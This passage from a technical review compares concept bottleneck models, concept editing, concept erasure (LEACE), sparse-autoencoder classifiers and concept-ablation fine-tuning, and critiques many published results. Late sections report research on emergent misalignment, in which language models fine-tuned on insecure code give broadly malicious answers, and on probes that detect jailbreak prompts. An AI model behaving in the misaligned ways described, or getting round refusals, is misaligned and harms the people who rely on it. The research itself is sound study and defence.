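Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a well-trained leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in his hybrid model's label predictor with those in the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. The average was 4.5 for two independent CBMs and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without L_int.

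This shows that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but 500 unnamed units can each have a small weight and still together determine the answer. The hybrid's large lead in accuracy suggests that this often happens.

He adds that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. I don't think this is true of a hard CBM. Its predictions depend only on its concept scores, so a reader who knows the label predictor can reproduce them. Missing concepts make the predictions less accurate, but no harder to trace. The hybrid, however, can predict different species for two birds with identical concept scores, and those scores can't explain the difference.

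A partial explanation may still be worth having, and Espinosa Zarlenga is right that complaints about interpretability need a measurable definition. One option is to replace the unnamed units with values guessed from the concepts, as Havasi and colleagues do, and count how many predictions change.

### Benign on which data?

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections under distribution shift and can help a model exploit spurious correlations. He regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. That is fair, but protection from shortcuts is one of the main reasons to expect a strict bottleneck to generalize better.

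Sufficiency offers no such protection, because it counts any information that predicts the label in the training data. In the TravelingBirds training set, the scene determines the species. With only 22 concepts, a residual that recorded the scene and nothing about the bird would be perfectly sufficient, and L_int would reward it. With all 112 concepts, the true values already identify the species, so L_int does not reward adding the scene, although the ordinary label loss still does. L_int therefore encourages a shortcut most when the concept list is short, which is also when leakage helps most.

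Unnamed units can also memorize training examples. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of these units at a time while training on a dataset of 717 scene types with only about 20 pictures each.

Neither Espinosa Zarlenga nor Verghese and colleagues tested the hybrids trained with L_int and L_mono on shifted images. The closest evidence is MixCEM's lead on TravelingBirds with 22 concepts, since MixCEM trains with a loss similar to L_int. But MixCEM also shrinks its residuals when its prediction of a concept is uncertain, which the hybrids don't do.

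## Can a classifier be repaired by deleting or editing concepts?

Correcting a concept by hand changes one prediction. If a model treats water in the background as evidence for "waterbird", someone has to correct it again for every landbird that turns up near a lake. A *global edit* changes the label predictor, so it affects every later prediction. In a linear label predictor, the score for class y is

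score_y = b_y + Σᵢ w_yi · sᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of concept i, w_yi is that concept's weight for the class, and b_y is a constant. To delete "lake" from "waterbird", a person sets one weight to zero. This takes seconds and needs no images.

### Deleting concepts from post-hoc models

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits on ten MetaShift tasks with five classes each. In each task, one class always appeared with a particular object in training but not in the test. In one task, for example, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, so the edit deleted the weight of "dog" for the class "table".

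Deleting a positive weight also lowers the class's score on pictures in general, so the model predicts "table" less often. A second version of the edit compensates by scaling up the remaining positive weights until they add up to the original total, including the deleted weight. If the deleted weight was 3 and the others add up to 3, each of the others doubles.

| Edit | Post-hoc CBM | Post-hoc CBM with bypass |
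| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Delete the concept | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Delete and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on pictures from the test domain | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deleting and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning without any new pictures. The hybrid model gained less, presumably because its bypass still carried information about the dog.

Most of the individual results are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each one covers only the 50 test pictures of the affected class. A model that always predicted "table" would score 100% by that measure, and rescaling pushes the model toward that prediction. This is a serious concern because most of the gain came from rescaling.

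A user study in the same paper had more reassuring results. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited models for nine tasks. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without knowing what the misleading object was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per task and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random from those ten lowered accuracy to 60.4%, and a program that chose deletions using the test data reached 74.0%.

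The appendix also gives accuracy over all five classes. When cars appeared with snow in training, for example, users' edits to the hybrid raised its accuracy on cars from 64.0% to 80.7% and its overall accuracy from 78.4% to 81.6%. The improvement on cars alone would raise overall accuracy by about 3.3 points, and the actual increase was 3.2, so the other four classes lost almost no accuracy.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

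Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues could not reproduce these gains in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Deletion left accuracy at 86.4%, with or without rescaling. In their own user study, participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly worse than random deletions. Even the program that used the test data lowered it to 74.7%, so poor choices by the users can't be the main reason. Their unedited models were much more accurate than the original paper's, so there may have been less to repair, or they may have measured accuracy differently. They also note that the original paper left out some details and code.

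*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeated six of the MetaShift tasks and found that deleting concepts lowered the average accuracy of a linear CBM from 85.0% to 78.1%. In one task, where beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in testing, deleting "cat" lowered accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%.

The linear model was 78% accurate on beds that had dogs instead of cats, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that it had relied entirely on the cat shortcut. The "cat" score may respond to dogs as well, or the deleted weight may have acted partly as a constant. If "cat" has a weight of 8 and a typical score of 0.5 on any picture, deleting it lowers the "bed" score by 4 whether or not there is a cat. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 92% to 98% after the same edit, as one would expect if the model had stopped answering "bed". Rescaling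 the other weights or raising the constant might have repaired much of this damage, but the paper reports only plain deletion.

Its own model, the Hoeffding CBM (HCBM), lost less, falling from 84.8% to 83.1%. HCBM replaces each concept's weight with a curve learned from gradient-boosted decision trees, so a concept's contribution can jump once its score passes a threshold and then stay level. The curves seem to make deletion safer, though deletion still didn't improve the model on average.

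### Removing the background from Waterbirds

The same paper has a more detailed experiment on Waterbirds. The HCBM used about ten concepts per class from a list of 533. The experimenters manually sorted these into bird concepts, such as "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", and background concepts, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree". They then either deleted the background concepts from the trained model or retrained it with bird concepts alone. As a check, they also retrained it with background concepts alone.

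| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCBM, all concepts | 99.6% | 58.0% | 89.3% | 34.9% |
| Background deleted, no retraining | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.1% | 11.7% |
| Retrained on bird concepts | 98.9% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 41.3% |
| Retrained on background concepts | 99.1% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 23.2% |
| Linear CBM, all concepts | 99.7% | 61.2% | 88.3% | 22.1% |
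| Linear CBM, retrained on bird concepts | 99.6% | 74.5% | 77.3% | 35.2% |

Deletion alone raised accuracy on landbirds on water by 40 points, but it also made the model classify most waterbirds as landbirds. A test on landbirds only would have missed this failure. The deleted concepts had supplied much of the score for "waterbird", and nothing replaced it.

The accuracy figures reported for the linear CBM after deletion are probably wrong. The paper reports 100% on both groups where bird and background match and 0% on both groups where they don't, and describes this as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left. But a model that always gave the same answer would get all the landbirds right and all the waterbirds wrong, or the reverse. To produce the reported figures, the model would have to identify the background perfectly after losing its background concepts.

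Retraining on bird concepts raised the HCBM's worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points and the linear model's by 13.1, but both models did worse on waterbirds on water, where the background had been helping them. Average accuracy over the four groups rose by 2.3 points for the HCBM and 3.8 for the linear model.

The background still heavily influenced the retrained HCBM, although all the model's remaining concepts described birds. It correctly classified 82.7% of waterbirds on water and 41.3% on land, a gap of 41 points. For landbirds, the gap between backgrounds was 31 points. Before retraining, these gaps were 54 and 42 points, so removing every background concept eliminated only about a quarter of the background's effect.

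### How the deleted information survives

The most likely reason is that the concept scores are poorly grounded. A score such as "duck-like body" probably rises when the picture contains water, and no edit to the label predictor can fix that.

Retraining can also rebuild the shortcut from the remaining background concepts. Suppose the "lake" score is always the average of the "sea" and "harbor" scores, and "lake" has a weight of 4 for "waterbird". After someone deletes "lake", retraining can add 2 to the weight of both "sea" and "harbor" without changing any prediction. Real concept scores are less exactly related, but a list of several hundred concepts has many near-substitutes.

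In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) show that a model retrained after users delete background concepts can still rely on the background. Their post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds originally relied on concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest". After users deleted the background concepts they had noticed and the model was retrained on the same images, its top concepts included "water" and "bamboo". In a dataset of cats and dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

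*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to remove a concept with less computation than full retraining. It estimates what the trained weights would have been if the concept had never been on the list. But the model it approximates is still trained on the same biased data, so other concepts can replace the removed one there too.

### Turning a deletion into training weights

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

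1. A person marks the concepts that shouldn't matter, such as "lake" and "forest".
2. The model scores every training picture for the marked concepts. Call a picture's scores v and its label y.
3. The method makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels, so that v and y are unrelated. A classifier then learns to tell the shuffled pairs from the real ones.
4. If that classifier gives a real pair the probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight u = η / (1 − η).
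5. Pictures with low weights are often blended with an image of a marked concept, while keeping their label. A waterbird on water might get a faint overlay of bamboo.
6. The model trains again on the weighted and blended pictures.

With an ideal classifier, the weight equals p(v)p(y) / p(v, y), which is large for combinations of background and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. The 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures include 56 waterbirds on land. If bird and background were independent, there would be about 825 of them, so each of the 56 should get a weight of 14.7. (The HCBM paper describes this group as unseen in training, which is incorrect for the standard dataset.)

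With one user's feedback, CBDebug gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. This raised the land share of the waterbirds' total weight from 5% to roughly 39%, still far below the 74% needed to make background independent of bird type. The correction is partial because the marked concepts identify the background imperfectly.

### Results with people and with a language model

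Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in two kinds of model. One was a post-hoc CBM that used 10 to 30 named concepts. The other was PIP-Net, whose 100 to 200 concepts are unnamed, recurring image patches that users judge from examples. In a second experiment, the language model GPT-3.5 marked the post-hoc CBM's concepts.

The GPT-3.5 experiment added two datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the misleading cue. In ISIC, the task is to recognize malignant skin lesions, and the misleading cues include rulers, ink and gel bubbles in the picture. The table shows AUROC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

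| Model and dataset | Marked by | Original | Deletion | Deletion, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | People | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | People | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | People | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | People | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
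| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CelebA | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, ISIC | GPT-3.5 | 39.3% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 58.0% |

CBDebug did best in every row, while deletion alone made the post-hoc CBM worse in five of its six rows. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that PIP-Net tolerated deletion better because it has many more concepts to fall back on.

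The results vary a lot between runs. The 51.9% for people's feedback on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16 points. With the post-hoc CBM, weighting without blending did slightly better on Waterbirds and CelebA, so most of the benefit there came from the weights. On CelebA, CBDebug also lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Afterwards, the model's top concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which a person would be unlikely to use to recognize dark hair.

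Enouen and Galhotra also tried two methods that need no human feedback, but only with PIP-Net on Waterbirds and MetaShift, not on CelebA or ISIC. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the pictures it got wrong. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to pictures the biased network does poorly on. JTT scored 71.7% on Waterbirds and 51.9% on MetaShift, no better than the original model. LfF scored 75.4% and 56.0%. CBDebug beat LfF by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, both within one standard deviation of CBDebug's results.

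### Editing networks that have no concept layer

People could edit concepts in image classifiers before post-hoc CBMs existed. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed how an ordinary network processes snow. They took one picture of a police van on a road and made a copy in which snow covered the road. They then adjusted one layer so that the snowy patch produced the output that the plain road had produced.

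If k is the layer's input for the snowy patch and v its original output for the road, the edited weights W′ should satisfy

f(k; W′) ≈ v

Many changes to the weights would achieve this. The method allows only an update that acts along a single direction, chosen to have little effect on inputs unlike snow. At about the same time, researchers developed similar edits for facts stored in language models.

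Editing the classifier with this single example reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. On 246 ordinary test pictures that contained snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three pictures. In a second test, sticking a label reading "iPod" on household objects made CLIP classify them as iPods. One edit that mapped the text to a blank area fixed every error.

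Santurkar and colleagues then ran a larger test with artificial changes such as wooden wheels. Editing with three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the resulting errors in *other* classes, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. But the method can't choose what to edit. Someone has to know that snow is a problem and that a snowy road should count as a road, while the same edit could be a mistake for a ski slope.

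Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) automated that choice in *Discover and Cure*. Their method, DISC, also trains an ordinary network, but uses a bank of 224 named concepts with 200 generated pictures of each. It divides the training pictures of each class into clusters and measures how strongly each cluster would push the network towards using a concept. If the push varies a lot between clusters, DISC treats the concept as spurious. For example, "bed" might help identify cats in indoor pictures but not in outdoor ones, while a cat's shape helps in both. DISC then blends pictures of beds into pictures of the other classes, so that beds no longer indicate cats, and repeats the process as training continues.

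On Waterbirds, DISC reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. JTT reached 86.7%, and GroupDRO, which uses the true group labels to focus on the worst group, reached 90.6%. On MetaShift, DISC scored 73.5%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training and 66.0% for GroupDRO. CBDebug later used DISC's generated concept images in its blending step.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DISC needs some exceptions in the data, such as cats that aren't on beds. CBDebug's weights need them too, even though a person has already named the misleading cue. If the data had no waterbirds on land, CBDebug would have to rely on its blended pictures.

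### The layer or the knowledge?

Most of the improvement probably comes from knowing which cue is spurious. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, deleting concepts helped when people chose them but not when they were chosen at random. DISC and the edits by Santurkar and colleagues both produced large gains without a concept layer. CBDebug's best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, well below what DISC, JTT and GroupDRO achieved with ordinary networks. The studies used different networks and tuning, which matters a great deal, as JTT scored 15 points lower in Enouen and Galhotra's experiments than in Wu and colleagues'. Still, none of these results suggests that a concept layer makes knowledge of the spurious cue more effective.

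Editing concepts often takes only common knowledge, such as that a lake isn't part of a bird. GPT-3.5 did about as well as the graduate students, even though pairs of students agreed only about half the time on which named concepts to mark.

CBDebug could be used to test directly whether the repair needs a concept layer. Its weights depend only on the labels and the scores for the marked concepts, and CLIP can produce those scores for any picture, so an ordinary classifier could train with the same weights. Enouen and Galhotra didn't try this. If the ordinary classifier improved as much, the concept layer's only role would be to help people find the cue.

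That role could still be useful, since the volunteers in the first user study found misleading concepts in half a minute without being told what to look for. But they could find them only because the cue was on the list under a recognizable name. Enouen and Galhotra deliberately included likely background concepts in their list, but a real hospital wouldn't know which ones to include. DISC's concept bank had no concept for the rulers in ISIC's skin pictures, and the method flagged "stripes" instead. A dermatologist who saw "stripes" on a list might reasonably keep it, thinking it described the lesion.

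Automatically assigned names are a further risk. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman et al. (2025) found that many active units didn't match their names in a CBM that first extracts units from a network and then names them. Deleting the unit named "lake" from such a model could remove a different concept and leave the model still able to use lakes in its predictions.

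## Do concept layers and concept edits help language models and game-playing agents?

Language models and game-playing agents learn shortcuts too. A model that is meant to distinguish nurses from professors may rely on gender, and an agent that plays Pong may position its paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Researchers name the concepts in such models in two ways, which need separate evidence because they can fail differently. Some choose the concepts in advance and train the model to detect them, as in a CBM, but the model may learn to detect a concept from the wrong cues. Others extract directions from a trained network and label them afterwards, but they may give a feature the wrong name or never find the concept that matters.

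### Language models with a concept layer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a text classifier, CB-LLM, whose concepts come from ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
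3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer.

The correction step raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1% on film reviews and from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp reviews. An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 94.6% and 97.8%.

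But the correction also makes the concept targets depend on the label. A positive review that complains about prices gets a zero for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative class. The encoder can therefore do well by detecting the review's overall sentiment, much as an encoder trained on CUB's species-level labels can do well by recognizing the species. Human raters gave the concepts 4.12 out of 5 for how well they matched the texts that activated them most, compared with 2.75 for an earlier design. These ratings probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since the texts with the highest "overpriced" scores are likely to be negative reviews that do mention prices.

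Sun and colleagues also deleted "overpriced" from the trained Yelp model. This changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices. The edit therefore mostly affected the intended reviews, but it isn't clear that the new labels are better, because a customer who found the food overpriced may well have disliked the restaurant.

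A second version of CB-LLM generates text. A short list of concepts can't determine the next word, so this version adds a bypass of unnamed units. To keep concept information out of the bypass, a linear classifier is trained to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, while the units are trained to make those predictions fail. With this training, setting a concept by hand produced text of the requested kind 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without it. The concepts were the datasets' own labels, such as "sports" and "business" for news. All the main experiments use ordinary test data, so they don't show how either version behaves under distribution shift. *Concept Layers* (2025) also criticizes CB-LLMs for being tied to one task and for depending on another language model for their concepts.

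In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a much larger concept model, with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. This description is hard to reconcile with the count in Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, which lists 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, because the unnamed three quarters could carry information that nobody has put into words.

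Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes changing harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, by suppressing concepts while the model runs. These edits target known failures. No one appears to have compared Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size on shifted data.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure edits a network's internal vectors without needing a concept layer. It uses labels for an unwanted concept, such as gender, to remove information about that concept from the vectors.

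An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction that the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats these steps until new probes do no better than guessing.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. Its goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. For a yes-or-no concept, this holds when the two groups have the same average vector. Among all edits that are linear apart from a constant shift, LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

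x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and the + marks a pseudoinverse. Reading from the right, the formula centers the vector, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, picks out the part that P projects onto, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. For a yes-or-no concept, P covers a single direction, and the formula simplifies to

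x′ = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁺σ]

where σ is the covariance between the vector and the concept.

Trouble starts when the unwanted concept is correlated with the wanted one. Suppose each biography's vector has two numbers. The first, z, is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the second, y, is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Half the people are women, half are nurses, and the correlation between z and y is 0.8. Then σ = (1, 0.8), and LEACE turns (z, y) into (0, y − 0.8z). The second number, which used to record only the profession, changes like this:

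| Person | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.8 |
| Male professor | −1 | −0.2 |
| Female professor | −1 | −1.8 |

The edit removes most of the evidence about profession for the most common kinds of people. If the second number also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a classifier predicts "nurse" when that number is above zero, the edit lowers the classifier's accuracy on female nurses from 98% to 66%.

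The guarantee also depends on the training distribution. If gender and profession are unrelated in the test data, the edited number averages −0.8 for women and +0.8 for men, so a linear probe can predict gender again, with the sign reversed.

Another problem with methods that rely on trained probes, like INLP, is that removing the probe's direction also damages any other features the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that the probe put some weight on other features even in a setting made as favorable as possible to learning only the concept's own features.

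*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's constraint with one applied separately within each class of the task. In the example, male and female nurses differ only in the first number, so erasing gender separately among nurses and among professors would leave the profession intact. But this requires some male nurses in the training data. The paper also describes SPLINCE, which keeps linear guardedness and preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label.

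### Features that people name afterwards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without being given any. It rewrites a network's internal vector as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where the vᵢ are learned directions, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to capture. Training pushes most of the strengths fᵢ(x) to zero, in the hope that the few remaining directions, called features, each mean something. People or language models then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

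Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature's strength were zero, and keep the features with large effects. The estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient of the loss, averaged over ten points between the original strength and zero.
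2. Have a person inspect each remaining feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the language model.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

The classifier used 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck probe, which predicts the profession using only how closely the model's vector matches a set of concepts chosen in advance. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the prediction agrees with the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

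| Method | Profession accuracy | Matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
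| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Both kinds of named concept helped a great deal, but the features named afterwards helped more. The concept probe gained 43 points on the worst group, one of the larger improvements for a concept layer under distribution shift, although the experiment had no random-concept control.

Retraining improved SHIFT further, but retraining post-hoc CBMs on biased bird pictures often restored the shortcut. One likely reason is that SHIFT removes gender features at many points inside the network, which leaves fewer substitutes for them. SHIFT also doesn't need exceptions in the training data, unlike methods that give extra weight to rare examples.

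This test covered only one pair of professions and one very small language model, with 70 million parameters. The judges also knew to look for gender because they had designed the test around it. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) adds some support from medical text. Blocking artifact-related features during fine-tuning improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, so the choice of features mattered.

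### Sparse features as inputs to a classifier

SHIFT deletes unwanted features and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. An approach closer to a CBM restricts a classifier to a few sparse features, in the hope that it will ignore irrelevant information, but this has done worse.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse-feature classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the language model Gemma-2-9B. The sparse-feature classifiers are logistic regressions on the features whose average strength differs most between the two classes. The ordinary probes use the model's full internal vector. On ordinary data, average performance fell slightly when the sparse-feature classifiers were added to the available methods and the best method was chosen on validation data.

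The study also used shifted test sets for eight tasks. Some contained text translated into another language, some had names spelled differently or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, and two were existing sets of unusually hard examples. The sparse-feature classifier often generalized worse than logistic regression on the full vector.

A feature that recognizes the phrase "living room" shows one way this happens. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature always responded more weakly than in English, with no response at all in French. Its label fit the training data, but the feature detected an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

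They also checked whether irrelevant features caused the failure. One language model described the top eight features for three tasks, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For the third task, recognizing politicians, the paper contradicts itself about whether removing features helped. Either way, these gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the failure must come from relevant features that don't transfer.

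The automatic names were sometimes wrong too. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse features on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The training data included several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and the 3,850 shifted examples used different jailbreaks. The shifted set also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

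Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. No single sparse feature could fit even the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test data, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each vector, which leaves out ε(x). That probe also did worse under shift, so ε(x) must have contained information about harmful intent. This resembles an incomplete concept set in a CBM, except that nobody chose what to leave out. The lost information may also explain why SHIFT worked better, since SHIFT deletes only a few features and the classifier can still use what the autoencoder missed.

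The ordinary probe also detects a concept specified in advance, because it is trained on examples labeled for "harmful intent". The result is therefore evidence against building a classifier from features that are named after they are learned, but not against specifying concepts in advance.

Sparse features helped both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that prompts in one class differed in formatting, for instance by ending in brackets, and cleaned the data before comparing the methods. That cleaning may also have helped the ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AI-written texts in one dataset more often ended in a period, but an ordinary probe revealed the same flaw. After its own results, the Google DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse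 Autoencoders*, found that the method recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is a generalization problem because the training data fit both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously in general".

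Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to block the broader lesson. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task and record how its internal vectors change.
2. Find the main directions of change with principal component analysis (PCA), or look for sparse-autoencoder features.
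3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most and mark the directions that express the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, this time removing the marked directions from its internal vectors at selected layers.
5. Stop removing them when the model goes into use.

The removal replaces each vector h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the marked directions. If the only marked direction is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The same projection applies to the training signal that flows backwards through the network. Pushing h along the marked direction at that layer can't reduce the training loss, so the new weights have no reason to learn to do it. The names come after the extraction here, as in SHIFT.

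*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original results. CAFT with directions from PCA cut the misalignment caused by insecure code roughly tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) later tested the same basic idea and found an even larger effect. It kept a small set of directions out of the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning, and none of the model's 2,100 answers were misaligned. When the same number of random directions were kept out instead, 27.5% of answers were still misaligned. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024% with the original set of directions kept out and 25.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

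Removing the directions only after training was much less effective, lowering misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%. A model that has already learned an unwanted behavior may express it in several ways, so deleting one can leave the others.

CAFT does less well when the model should also learn something useful from the same data. Riché and colleagues set up nine such cases. In one, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than several other methods, including *preventative steering*, which adds a push towards the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. The uncertainty was large. This also isn't an exact test of the original method, because Riché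 and colleagues found their directions in a model trained on separate data showing only the unwanted trait.

The right directions also depend on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned after training on bad medical advice, but removing one taken from a copy trained on insecure code made it *more* misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT needs new features and human interpretation for every model, and that the original work tested only two. The PCA version doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, but someone still has to interpret the directions.

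Drake and Eberstadt also made a model worse by steering it away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions did not raise it. They conclude that removing a direction helps when the misaligned persona is a shortcut for fitting the data, as with insecure code, but can increase misalignment when the persona is part of a broader solution.

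Steering differs from CAFT's projection, however. A constant push away from the trait trains the weights to compensate with an opposing push, which remains when the steering stops. Preventative steering instead pushes toward the trait during training, so the weights don't have to supply that push. A projection cancels any movement along the direction, so an opposing push would have no benefit. The result is a warning about steering, but it doesn't directly show that CAFT would fail on the same data.

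### A shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) provides the clearest test of a concept layer in game-playing agents. Its agents, called SCoBots, learn Atari games by trial and error and choose their moves based on concepts specified in advance. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colors. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree that people can read.

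On nine games, SCoBots scored at least as well as agents that learn from pixels. Some of these scores were achieved with human help, such as removing irrelevant concepts or adding rewards.

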